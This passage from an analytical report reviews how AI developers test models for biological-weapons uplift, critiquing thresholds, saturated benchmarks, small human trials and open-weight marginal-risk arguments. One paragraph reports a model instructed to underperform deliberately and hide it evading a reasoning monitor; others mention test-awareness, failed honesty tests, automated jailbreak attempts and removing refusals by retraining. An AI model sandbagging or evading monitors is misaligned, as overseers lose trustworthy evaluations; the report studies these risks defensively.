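Astra reached none of the four marks, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI also published the marks, which answers part of Stein-Perlman's 2025 complaint that the company had not said what result would change its mind. But it expects to change both the methods and the marks. It said the marks for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them.

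On the gene therapy task, Astra scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but on the human protein task the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40. Two more gains of that size would reach the mark.

Three of the four tests were new. They replaced two that OpenAI reported for the last time, and it had good reasons to drop them. In one, the model had to find the single protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, but it wasn't told that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label that the testers had left in the software. Someone who knew there was one correct answer could have scored about 20% by guessing, so Astra's score of 0% is weak evidence of how much biology it knows. The other test scored DNA designs using another computer model's predictions, so a design that would fail in a laboratory could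 still score well. Most of the replacements are clearly better because they check answers against unpublished laboratory measurements.

All four current tests are rule-out evaluations for the first route to Critical, in which the model helps an expert. OpenAI argues, for instance, that the human protein task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited ability to design. That is reasonable for a model working alone, but the threshold is about an expert who has the model's help, and none of the four tests includes an expert. An expert could supply judgement that the model lacks, use specialised software for the predictions, and use the model for everything else.

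Low scores are also reassuring only if the model was trying. To check whether it would notice Astra doing badly on purpose, OpenAI told the model to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, while the same monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The experiment showed that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but gave no evidence that it had done so on the biology tests.

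Results changed very little with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that the model scored slightly lower on the High tests and slightly higher overall on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz doubted that the model was Critical but was not confident, partly because it might have been deliberately underperforming. SecureBio also found no distinct step change in biological ability. In its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and lower on two other sets of biology questions.

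### What happened when GPT-5 worked with a laboratory

In most of the prediction tests, a model is given data and has to produce an answer, whereas a research team can try something, see it fail and try again. OpenAI studied this trial-and-error work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and published the results in December 2025. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research* (2025) presents the study as an exploration of both the promise and the risks of AI-assisted experiments.

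A study used GPT-5 to try to make a common molecular biology procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments. OpenAI reported that the model had introduced a novel mechanism. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) described the study as the first to show that GPT-5 could do this kind of work, and noted that AI had progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on physical experiments.

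The study measured improvement in a procedure, not uplift, so it provides almost no evidence about novices. It is more relevant to the Critical threshold, because OpenAI lists the need for creative ideas among the main obstacles to reaching it, and in this study an older model contributed such an idea to real laboratory work. The study also suggests that a low score on a prediction test could understate what the same model would achieve with a laboratory, because a team that can run experiments doesn't need its first prediction to be right.

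The result applies only partly to weapons. Efficiency in a simple, harmless system is easy to measure, and the researchers could repeat the experiment as often as they liked. Someone developing a novel threat would have no safe or quick way to find out whether it worked as intended, and would have to keep the work secret. The study shows that a model can improve a procedure when it gets fast, reliable feedback, which an attacker would often lack.

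A second project is relevant to the other route to Critical, in which the model does everything itself. GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks, analysed the results and planned the next round. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people only prepared the system and loaded and unloaded materials, and the project produced about 150,000 data points in six months. Very few attackers could get access to such a facility, but the project shows that a model can already take over much of the experimental cycle for harmless work in a purpose-built laboratory.

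### New tests without a mark

None of the four tests OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra covered that second route. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it added three tests, including an exploratory one of that route. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes the company's descriptions of all three.

The first evaluation tests whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide what to try. The second evaluation requires the model to devise new computational methods for biology, and scores each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for.

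The third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The task represents several weeks of work with harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance after the start. The simulated facility was advanced and well equipped.

OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concern on this last test. A sensible threshold is hard to set for a new kind of test before seeing some results, and publishing an exploratory test is better than keeping it private. But no score on it could have automatically changed the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that determine High and Critical from what it calls "additional informational assessments". Without a threshold for the laboratory workflow,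 OpenAI has an indicative threshold for only one of the two routes to Critical.

### What two experts can establish

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also tried a new form of expert red teaming. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a helpful-only version of the model in a secure setting. They used short, open-ended prompts to see whether it would reveal sensitive, non-public information or devise new threats. The prompts imitated someone at an early stage who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for dangerous ideas.

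The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and that it struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders with only the experts' conclusions.

Two experts are enough to show that a danger exists, but not to rule it out. If the model had given them one credible new idea, OpenAI would have had to take it seriously, however many other people had failed to get one. But if one expert in ten would know how to draw a dangerous idea out of the model, two experts chosen at random would both fail to get one about 80% of the time.

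The exercise is also a poor test of the Critical threshold. One way a model can meet that threshold involves helping an expert, who would probably ask detailed questions, challenge weak answers and keep going for weeks. OpenAI had its experts imitate someone with much less knowledge. The result is some evidence that the model does not produce novel threats when asked in general terms, but it doesn't show what a determined specialist could do with the model.

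### Less testing, or less decisive testing?

OpenAI has not stopped testing for biological risk, and there is little sign that it is running fewer automated tests. At the end of October, it still ran TroubleshootingBench, one of the test sets it may retire, on a specialised life-science model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists that test and seven other biology tests, including all four tests for the Critical capability level.

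OpenAI's record shows a decline in published comparisons between people with and without a model. OpenAI reported such comparisons for GPT-4, GPT-4o and ChatGPT agent, but no new one for GPT-6 Astra. Turner's account of the new biological tests for GPT-6.2 does not include one either. Judging by the published record, critics are right about this part of OpenAI's programme.

The results of the remaining tests also affect OpenAI's decisions less than they used to. A better score on the High tests has no effect, and a worse one has not yet led OpenAI to lower the rating. Biology has also become less prominent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, and none is about the model's biological abilities.

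OpenAI has acted on some bad test results. In late September it called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The cancellation and the Critical rating in computer security suggest that OpenAI acts when a test result is clear and the measures it would trigger are not already in place.

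In biology, only the Critical tests could now produce a result of that kind. They are newer and better grounded in laboratory data than the tests they replaced, but they rely on provisional cutoff scores and don't include experts, even though the threshold is partly about what an expert could do with the model. The most direct test would give two groups of experts the same difficult but harmless design problem and let only one group use the model. OpenAI ran this kind of comparison with biologists in 2024, when its models were much weaker and the result mattered far less.

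## What do Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the open-weight developers report?

Developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI vary in how much they report, from long safety reports to nothing. Google DeepMind devoted about twelve pages of its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, reported no biological tests of its R1 model in 2025. One of the most detailed accounts of an open-weight model comes from Reflection, a start-up that released its first model, Beam, in November 2026.

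### Google DeepMind's longer reports

The CBRN section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers how an attacker might use the model, what the model can do, testing by outsiders, and whether the model might recognise a test or do badly on purpose. The company also tested its safeguards, including how well they withstand attempts to extract chemical and biological help. Its published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 came from six multiple-choice tests, so it has expanded its biological testing, or at least its account of it. The Gemini 4 report has no separate section on human uplift trials, but the 2025 comparison of developers found no earlier trials that the company could have dropped.

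Google DeepMind judges its models against levels set in its Frontier Safety Framework. At a critical capability level, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company's April 2026 framework also includes tracked capability levels, and the company assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both kinds for CBRN. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recorded that Google DeepMind was testing for CBRN uplift level 1 and that its model remained below the alert threshold, which gives early warning that a model may be approaching a critical level.

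Google DeepMind tests on a fixed schedule and relies on a safety buffer, treating a model below the alert threshold as acceptably safe. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record, the company gave the Gemini 3.1 Pro update extra cybersecurity tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold in that field, and it kept its CBRN protections switched on.

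The update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the first model SecureBio has tested to outscore every expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test. A question set can't show that the model reached a critical level. But a buffer is only safe if no single update uses it up, and a version number is a poor guide to how much a model has improved at biology.

### xAI and Meta

In 2025, xAI said it had installed filters on Grok 4 to limit biological misuse, but did not say what the filters did. By April 2026 it was publishing more, including a CBRN capability assessment in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which gives methods and results separately from the tests of malicious use. Users can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several working together, so a capability test should use whichever mode performs better.

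The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but found that its framework did not specify what protections would follow if a model crossed one. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the European company Mistral. These grades cover safety as a whole, so a company could fail and still have run reasonable biology tests.

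Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4, now mainly of historical interest, mentioned a novice uplift trial but gave no results. Readers could not tell whether the trial had found no effect, found a large effect or been inconclusive.

By December 2025, Meta also had a safety framework that the Future of Life Institute called relatively comprehensive. It was the only framework in the comparison with outcome-based thresholds, which set limits based on the harm a model could lead to. The reviewers thought Meta's trigger for protections was too high and that it was unclear who would make the decision.

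The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from Meta's competitor Reflection, compares Beam with twelve other open-weight models, including Meta's newer one, Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk biology requests, more than any other model. All thirteen models beat the human reference score on questions about dangerous pathogens. Muse Glimmer's refusals are to Meta's credit, but anyone who downloads the model can try to train them out.

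### No test reported, or no test done?

The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "None" under biological and chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1. This describes only what DeepSeek published, and the company may have tested the model privately or not at all. Similarly, the Institute's count of zero human trials for Meta that month doesn't establish that Meta ran none, since the Llama 4 card had mentioned one.

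An unreported test has almost no value to the public, because nobody outside the developer can check it or hold the developer to it. But a developer that already has results can fix this within days by publishing them or showing them to an independent reviewer, whereas one that has never tested must first build a testing programme.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, do not appear to have published biological uplift tests of their recent models. In Reflection's comparison of thirteen models, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 60% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The reference score is 31%, which is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. On questions requiring rare expert knowledge, Kimi K3 scored highest of the thirteen, with 47.9%, and Qwen 3.8 Max came second, with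 43.4%. The reference score for biologists with doctorates was 14%.

These results show that the models have the knowledge, whether or not their developers tested for it, but they came too late to influence the models' release.

In the table, "none reported" means that a reviewer checked what the developer had published and found none. "None known" is weaker, meaning only that no public account is known.

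| Developer and model | Kinds of test | People in an uplift trial | Results published | Threshold judgement | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Capability levels, question sets, checks for deliberate underperformance | No section on one | In a safety report | Assessed against critical and tracked levels | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (2026) | CBRN capability assessment | None known | In the system card | Assessed under its own framework | Yes |
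| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Novice uplift trial | Yes, number not given | No | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | None reported | None known | None reported | None known | Reflection, on later models |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | None known | Ten, in Reflection's trial | By Reflection | None known | Reflection |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | None known | None known | By Reflection | None known | Reflection |
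| Reflection, Beam (2026) | Question sets, DNA design tasks, refusal tests | 20, all with a model | In a technical report | "Limited" | Gray Swan, Handshake, Mercor |

### Why open weights change the argument

If a hosted model does badly on a test, its developer can tighten a filter, ban an account or replace the model, even after release. OpenAI replaced an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, after SecureBio found it too willing to help. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do any of this for copies that other people run.

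The start-up Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible and that it cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard, because users can remove them with further training. It therefore trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its CBRN and cybersecurity tests on those versions. FAR.AI, an outside organisation, also tested Inkling for dangerous CBRN abilities. Thinking Machines concluded that the versions without refusals remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

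This is the right kind of test for an open release, but training a model to comply is different from training it to be better at biology, and a capable attacker might attempt both. The company also published its conclusion only in general terms, without the scores readers would need to judge how close the comparison was.

Removing dangerous documents from the training data is a safeguard that could still work after a model's release, because the model may never learn what they contain. Thinking Machines thinks this is promising for biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that are hard to work out by reasoning. In early studies, such filtering lowered scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact. The company still calls whether filtering works an open question, since a strong enough model might reconstruct what its developer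 left out. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, and says it will add filtering aimed at individual harms in future models.

Without lasting safeguards, an open-weight developer can argue that a release is safe either because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because it adds little to what people can already download. Question sets no longer support the first argument. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.1% for experts, and beat the human reference on all three of the other sets. Reflection relied on the second argument, known as marginal risk.

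Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons under its Open Safety Framework, which means the model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model can therefore do far better than human experts and still be rated Limited if similar open-weight models do too. Beam had the highest score of the thirteen models on the pathogen questions, at 61%, but four others scored within about one percentage point of it.

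### The Beam trial

Reflection also ran a human trial, which few open-weight developers are known to have done. An outside company recruited people with no science or engineering background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with the model names hidden. They had five hours to write, but not carry out, a laboratory plan for reconstructing a known dangerous virus, using only their assigned model.

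An expert graded the plans pass or fail on each of 14 weighted indicators. The indicators made up 80% of the score, and the remaining 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of steps. Reflection left several key indicators out of the rubric so that the rubric would not become dangerous.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but nearly all of that difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

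Reflection described the result as "not statistically significant" and treated it as one factor in its release decision. It saw evidence that Beam was slightly safer, but concluded only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The design supports part of that conclusion. The trial had no group working without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero even with a model's help, so they can't have gained anything that the rubric measures, at least in a five-hour exercise on paper. This suggests that a typical person without scientific training could not get far with either model.

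The score of 56 was a significant outlier, as Reflection said, but it still matters because the danger from novices lies mainly with the unusual few who succeed. Someone without a science background, using only a downloadable model, earned a substantial mark in five hours, though that doesn't mean the plan would have worked. Reflection can't tell how much Kimi K3 contributed, because it doesn't know what the same person would have written without it.

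The absence of such a person from the Beam group is also weak evidence about Beam. Even if one novice in ten could do equally well with Beam, a group of ten would include no such novice about 35% of the time.

Refusals may also have affected the comparison. In a separate test, the released version of Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the early version used in the trial behaved similarly, some of the Beam group may have scored zero because the model refused to help rather than because it lacked the ability. Beam scored 52% on the virology questions and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, though Kimi K3 did about ten points better on two broader sets of biology questions. An attacker could remove Beam's refusals, but Reflection's biological section describes no test of a version without them.

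The same problem weakens some of the outside testing. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get operational help from Beam in 50 biological scenarios, with up to 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. This is useful evidence about Beam as a hosted product, but it measures how well the model's refusals withstand prompting, and someone who has retrained a copy to comply doesn't need to get past those refusals.

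Reflection acknowledged that its trial could not measure hands-on skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, and that a result for one virus might not apply to others. It says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. Those trials could fill some of the gaps, but they will report after Beam's release, when nobody can recall the weights if the results are bad.

### Does each release raise the baseline for the next?

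In its simplest form, the marginal-risk argument is correct. Suppose an attacker can already download a model that gives a 1% chance of success. A new model that also gives 1% adds no risk, so keeping it private would deprive researchers of it without protecting anybody. If the new model gives 1.2%, the expected harm it adds is the extra 0.2 percentage points multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm each success would cause.

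Small additions can accumulate over successive releases, even if every developer applies the test honestly. Once the best available model gives a 1.2% chance of success, another developer can publish one that gives 1.4% and again report a small addition. If each new model raises the chance by a tenth, and developers consider a tenth immaterial, the chance will be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

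A developer needs a sensitive test to notice that a model is better than its predecessors and has raised the baseline, so defenders of the argument cannot assume that it would. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and scores as lopsided as Reflection's make detection harder. Several models in a row could each bring a considerable improvement without the trial detecting it. Automated tests are more precise, but they measure how well a model answers questions, not what a person could do with its help.

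The comparison also shifts responsibility to the developers who released the earlier models. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 in its human trial, but Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, is not known to have published an uplift test of it. If Kimi K3 was too dangerous to release, showing that Beam is no worse would mean only that withholding Beam would not have removed an existing danger, not that Beam is safe. The least cautious developer can therefore set the standard for all the others, including those that test carefully.

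This chain of comparisons has already begun. Thinking Machines released Inkling after finding it comparable to existing open-weight models, and Reflection then used Inkling as one of the models it compared Beam with. Judging by the published scores, Beam does not seem to have raised the baseline much. Inkling scored 55.5% on the virology questions to Beam's 52%, and Beam's lead on the pathogen questions was too small to matter. But the same method would have allowed a small increase, and Reflection says it wants to bring open models closer to the frontier "with every release".

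A new model may help an attacker even if it is no more capable overall than an existing one. It may be cheaper to run, easier to customise or better at a step where the old one fails, and the attacker can use one to check the other's work. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. That probably matters little to someone who needs a single plan and can afford either model, but it could matter more to someone running many agents for weeks. Thinking Machines wrote that a finding of no advance in dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility and customisability would make harmful abilities easier to use.

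Measuring uplift against a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's policy, would reveal gradual growth. An open-weight developer could report both how much its model adds to the best one already available and how much it adds compared with having no such models. The first figure is relevant to whether withholding the model would help. The second measures the total uplift from successive releases, and a developer could set a limit on it that stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model. Reflection could have made a first estimate of the second figure by adding ten people to its trial who used only the internet.

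## Can the automated tests still tell a dangerous model from a safe one?

In Reflection's November 2026 comparison of thirteen open-weight models, the weakest scored 48.3% on questions about dangerous pathogens, well above the human experts' 31%. A developer that used the experts' score as its safety limit would have to treat all thirteen as possibly dangerous, and the scores would not help it identify the dangerous ones.

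### Why passing stopped meaning much

A rule-out evaluation assumes that any dangerous model would pass it. In an invented example, a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give a novice serious help. Every model capable of that would pass the laboratory's question set, but only one in ten less capable models would. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to zero. If it passes, the chance rises to about 71%, and the laboratory has good reason to investigate.

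Suppose models then get much better at answering questions, and nine in ten of the less helpful ones pass too. Failing would still clear a model, but few models would fail. Passing would raise the chance only slightly, to about 22%.

The example assumes that models got better at answering the questions without becoming much more useful to a novice. If they also became much more useful, the laboratory should have raised its 20% estimate, and the passes were a real warning. A question set can't show which happened, because it measures only how well models answer the questions.

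### The scores up to late 2026

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* evaluated 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that the top score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold in about three years. SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) says in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that GPT-4o had already matched the median expert. Later models scored well above the experts' average of 22.1% on the full test.

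| Date | Model | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 59% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which measured the model without Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Claude figures are Anthropic's own. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that developers have used different variants of the test. A gap of a few points between companies therefore means little.

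The scoring also makes the lead over experts look larger than it is. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct one and no incorrect ones. On questions with five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right. At 85% per statement, the score would double to 44%, and at 90% it would reach 59%. These figures are only illustrative, because the real questions vary in length and the statements aren't independent, but a model can double the experts' score without knowing twice as much virology.

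SecureBio has since built more question sets, and leading models have passed the human mark on those too.

| Question set | Human reference | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best of 13 open-weight models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.1% (21.1% for text only) | 52.0% | 56.4% (text only, second version) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
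| World-Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The human figures are rough because most experts answered only some of the questions. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio found one expert who beat GPT-5.5, but that person answered only two questions.

A new test can quickly stop being useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. SecureBio built World-Class Biology to detect when a model could stand in for a scientist with rare, specialised expertise. The version it shared with developers dates from February 2026, and by April GPT-5.5 was scoring almost four times the human average. There was therefore hardly any time when a low score could have offered reassurance about the leading models.

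Multi-step tasks have not remained useful for much longer. Biologists with doctorates averaged 24% on SecureBio's set of computer-based laboratory tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists three open-weight models that succeeded in every attempt they completed at one of those tasks, a DNA design exercise. Beam succeeded in 82.1% of its completed attempts and ranked eleventh out of thirteen. The exercise had only ten items, and nobody made the DNA to check that the designs would work.

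### When is a test saturated?

In 2025, Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because its models had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Both positions make sense for different uses of the test. It could no longer show that a leading model was safe, because models had already outscored the experts. It could still show that one model was better than another, and scores rose by about fifteen points over the next year.

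It may now be losing that second use. The best scores have stayed in the fifties since April 2026, and the highest achievable score is probably below 100%. Ho and Berg noted that some questions are so specialised that experts barely agree on the answers. In the five-statement example, if the answer key were wrong about one statement in twenty, a model that judged every statement correctly would score 77%.

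An average can also hide progress. If every model answers the same 80 questions out of 100 correctly, a model that doubles its success on the remaining 20, from five to ten, raises its total only from 85% to 90%. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), addresses this with item response theory, which uses the pattern of answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The study found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but some hard ones still separate the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk, so a flat overall score would be a poor reason to be less concerned.

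### What Epoch AI found in 2025

Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were public, and two of them were largely saturated by June 2025.

One of the saturated sets, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, resembled a science quiz. Its designers built it to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure practical laboratory ability. The other, LAB-Bench, covered ordinary research tasks. One part of it, ProtocolQA, tested whether models could find the error in a faulty procedure. Ho and Berg questioned what ProtocolQA measured, because an attacker could simply look up the correct procedure.

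They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. Its questions require practical knowledge that is hard to find online, and models had beaten experts on it despite its difficulty. But they were still reluctant to infer uplift from any multiple-choice test.

The unpublished tests were harder to assess. Companies often left out how they had elicited the model's best performance, who had done the red teaming or what range of scores was possible. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was justified, but saw no danger in publishing details like these. Without such details, the pair could "do little more than take what the labs say on trust", although companies have an incentive to test too lightly or report too little. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given a risk threshold for any individual test, though OpenAI has since done so for most of its biological tests.

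None of the tests measured hands-on laboratory skill, and at best they touched on whether an attacker could get access to a well-equipped laboratory. Sceptics consider skill and access the main obstacles to an attack. Ho and Berg thought the objections had some merit but could be overstated. Virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, some practical knowledge can be written down, and many people already have access to laboratories.

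They concluded that the tests made it plausible that a model could enable an amateur to make a weapon, but were not strong evidence of it. Although they criticized Anthropic's uplift thresholds, they thought the company was largely justified in giving Opus 4 stronger protections.

### From a score to a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers on what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements fall short of estimating real-world risk. They fall far short, because a score of 58% on virology questions doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed or how much harm they would do.

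Question sets also leave out how people use a model. The Virology Capabilities Test covers only a single exchange, as Cai notes, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that real work is long and complex.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), another review, calls this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. It finds that researchers have often not established construct validity for biological tests, because accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. There is some evidence of a connection, since Cai reports that SecureBio tried some model-written procedures in a laboratory and confirmed that they worked. That result supports the tests of those particular tasks, but it does not cover the whole route from a question to a weapon.

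*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policy should not rely on assessments that "lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". It calls for more precise accounts of how a model would increase physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls in realistic conditions. This is a good argument against treating a high score as proof of danger, or a low score as good evidence of safety, when nobody knows how the test relates to the risk.

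### How a score can be too low

Elicitation can fail for trivial reasons. In Reflection's tests, some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which would have made the marking software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection noticed the problem and corrected it for every model.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. On another DNA task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its average rose to 51.6%, and its rank from eleventh to fifth, when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each item. An attacker who could tell good answers from bad ones would get something closer to the higher figure, while others would do no better than the lower one.

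Refusals can have an even larger effect. In SecureBio's comparison, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens, but on the few it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5. If refusals had counted as wrong answers, it would have scored below 10%, far under the human reference of 31%, and a simple rule-out test would have cleared it. Excluding refusals could inflate the score if the questions a model agrees to answer are easier than the rest.

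Even deciding what counts as a refusal can be difficult. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without learned refusals, which largely avoids the problem. Reflection marked refusals as wrong answers on three of its four question sets and did not record them separately.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI lists this possibility among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

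These errors matter more on new, harder tests, where laboratories again use a model's failure as evidence of safety, than on a test that leading models already pass.

### Harder tests or a moving standard?

Supporters of replacing saturated tests say the new ones are designed to answer better questions. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's work as moving beyond testing a model's knowledge of biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe gives another reason to replace the current tests. Human experts write the questions and answers, so once models outperform the best experts, nobody can write a harder question and be sure of the answer. Donoughe proposes having models predict the results of original experiments, then running the experiments to check the predictions. OpenAI's newer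 tests for the Critical threshold use this approach.

Critics say that companies raise the standard whenever a model meets it, which would mean that no result could ever count against a release. Some evidence supports this. After o1-preview matched experts on ProtocolQA, OpenAI introduced an open-ended version that its models failed. Anthropic made its DNA screening test much harder to pass before it decided to retire it. But passes have also led to stronger protections, which Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted in 2025 partly because their models had become too capable for the tests to show that they were safe.

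Making a test harder also makes a failure weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a model could help someone reproduce a known weapon without being able to answer questions that only a handful of scientists understand. In the earlier example, every model that could help a novice passed the question set, so a failure reduced the chance of danger from 20% to zero. Suppose the replacement is so hard that only half of those models pass, and no others do. A pass would show that the model was dangerous, but a failure would leave an 11% chance that it was.

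A harder test is legitimate progress if the company uses it to check for a higher threshold and concedes that it can no longer rule out that its model has reached the lower one. OpenAI has done this by keeping its High rating and using new tests for Critical. If a company used a model's failure on the harder test to argue that the model was still below the old threshold, it would in effect be raising that threshold.

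A company can reasonably retire a test when its marking is unreliable, when developers have trained models to do well on it, or when every relevant model gets the same score. Anthropic dropped DNA screening because the marking was unreliable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that training models to do well on a test can raise their scores without improving the underlying ability. Before retiring a test, the company should run it and its replacement on the same models. Anthropic did this with the two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and Opus 5 led Mythos 5 on one but trailed it on the other. If each model had taken only one version, readers could have mistaken a change in the questions for a change in ability.

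When a company retires a test but still draws the conclusion that the test supported, the loss of evidence is easy to miss. In November 2025, Anthropic cited its computational biology tasks as one of two tests on which Opus 4.5 stayed below the level for concern. By April it had withdrawn some of those tasks because of problems with their wording and scoring. These problems were a good reason to stop using the tasks, but they also weakened the earlier reassurance. Anthropic said only that the withdrawn tasks had played a very limited role.

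Developers have little reason to discard a saturated question set completely, because it costs little to run. It can still clear a small or weak model, and if a new model scores much lower than its predecessor, the cause is probably refusals or a faulty set-up. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of results from nine companies over more than three years, with the same settings for every model, partly to show when a test has saturated.

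Donoughe acknowledges that while experiments can show whether a prediction was right, the value of a new idea or research direction may take years to become clear. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 depends largely on the model's lack of originality and judgement, and no automated test can yet reliably check either.

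## What have trials with human participants found?

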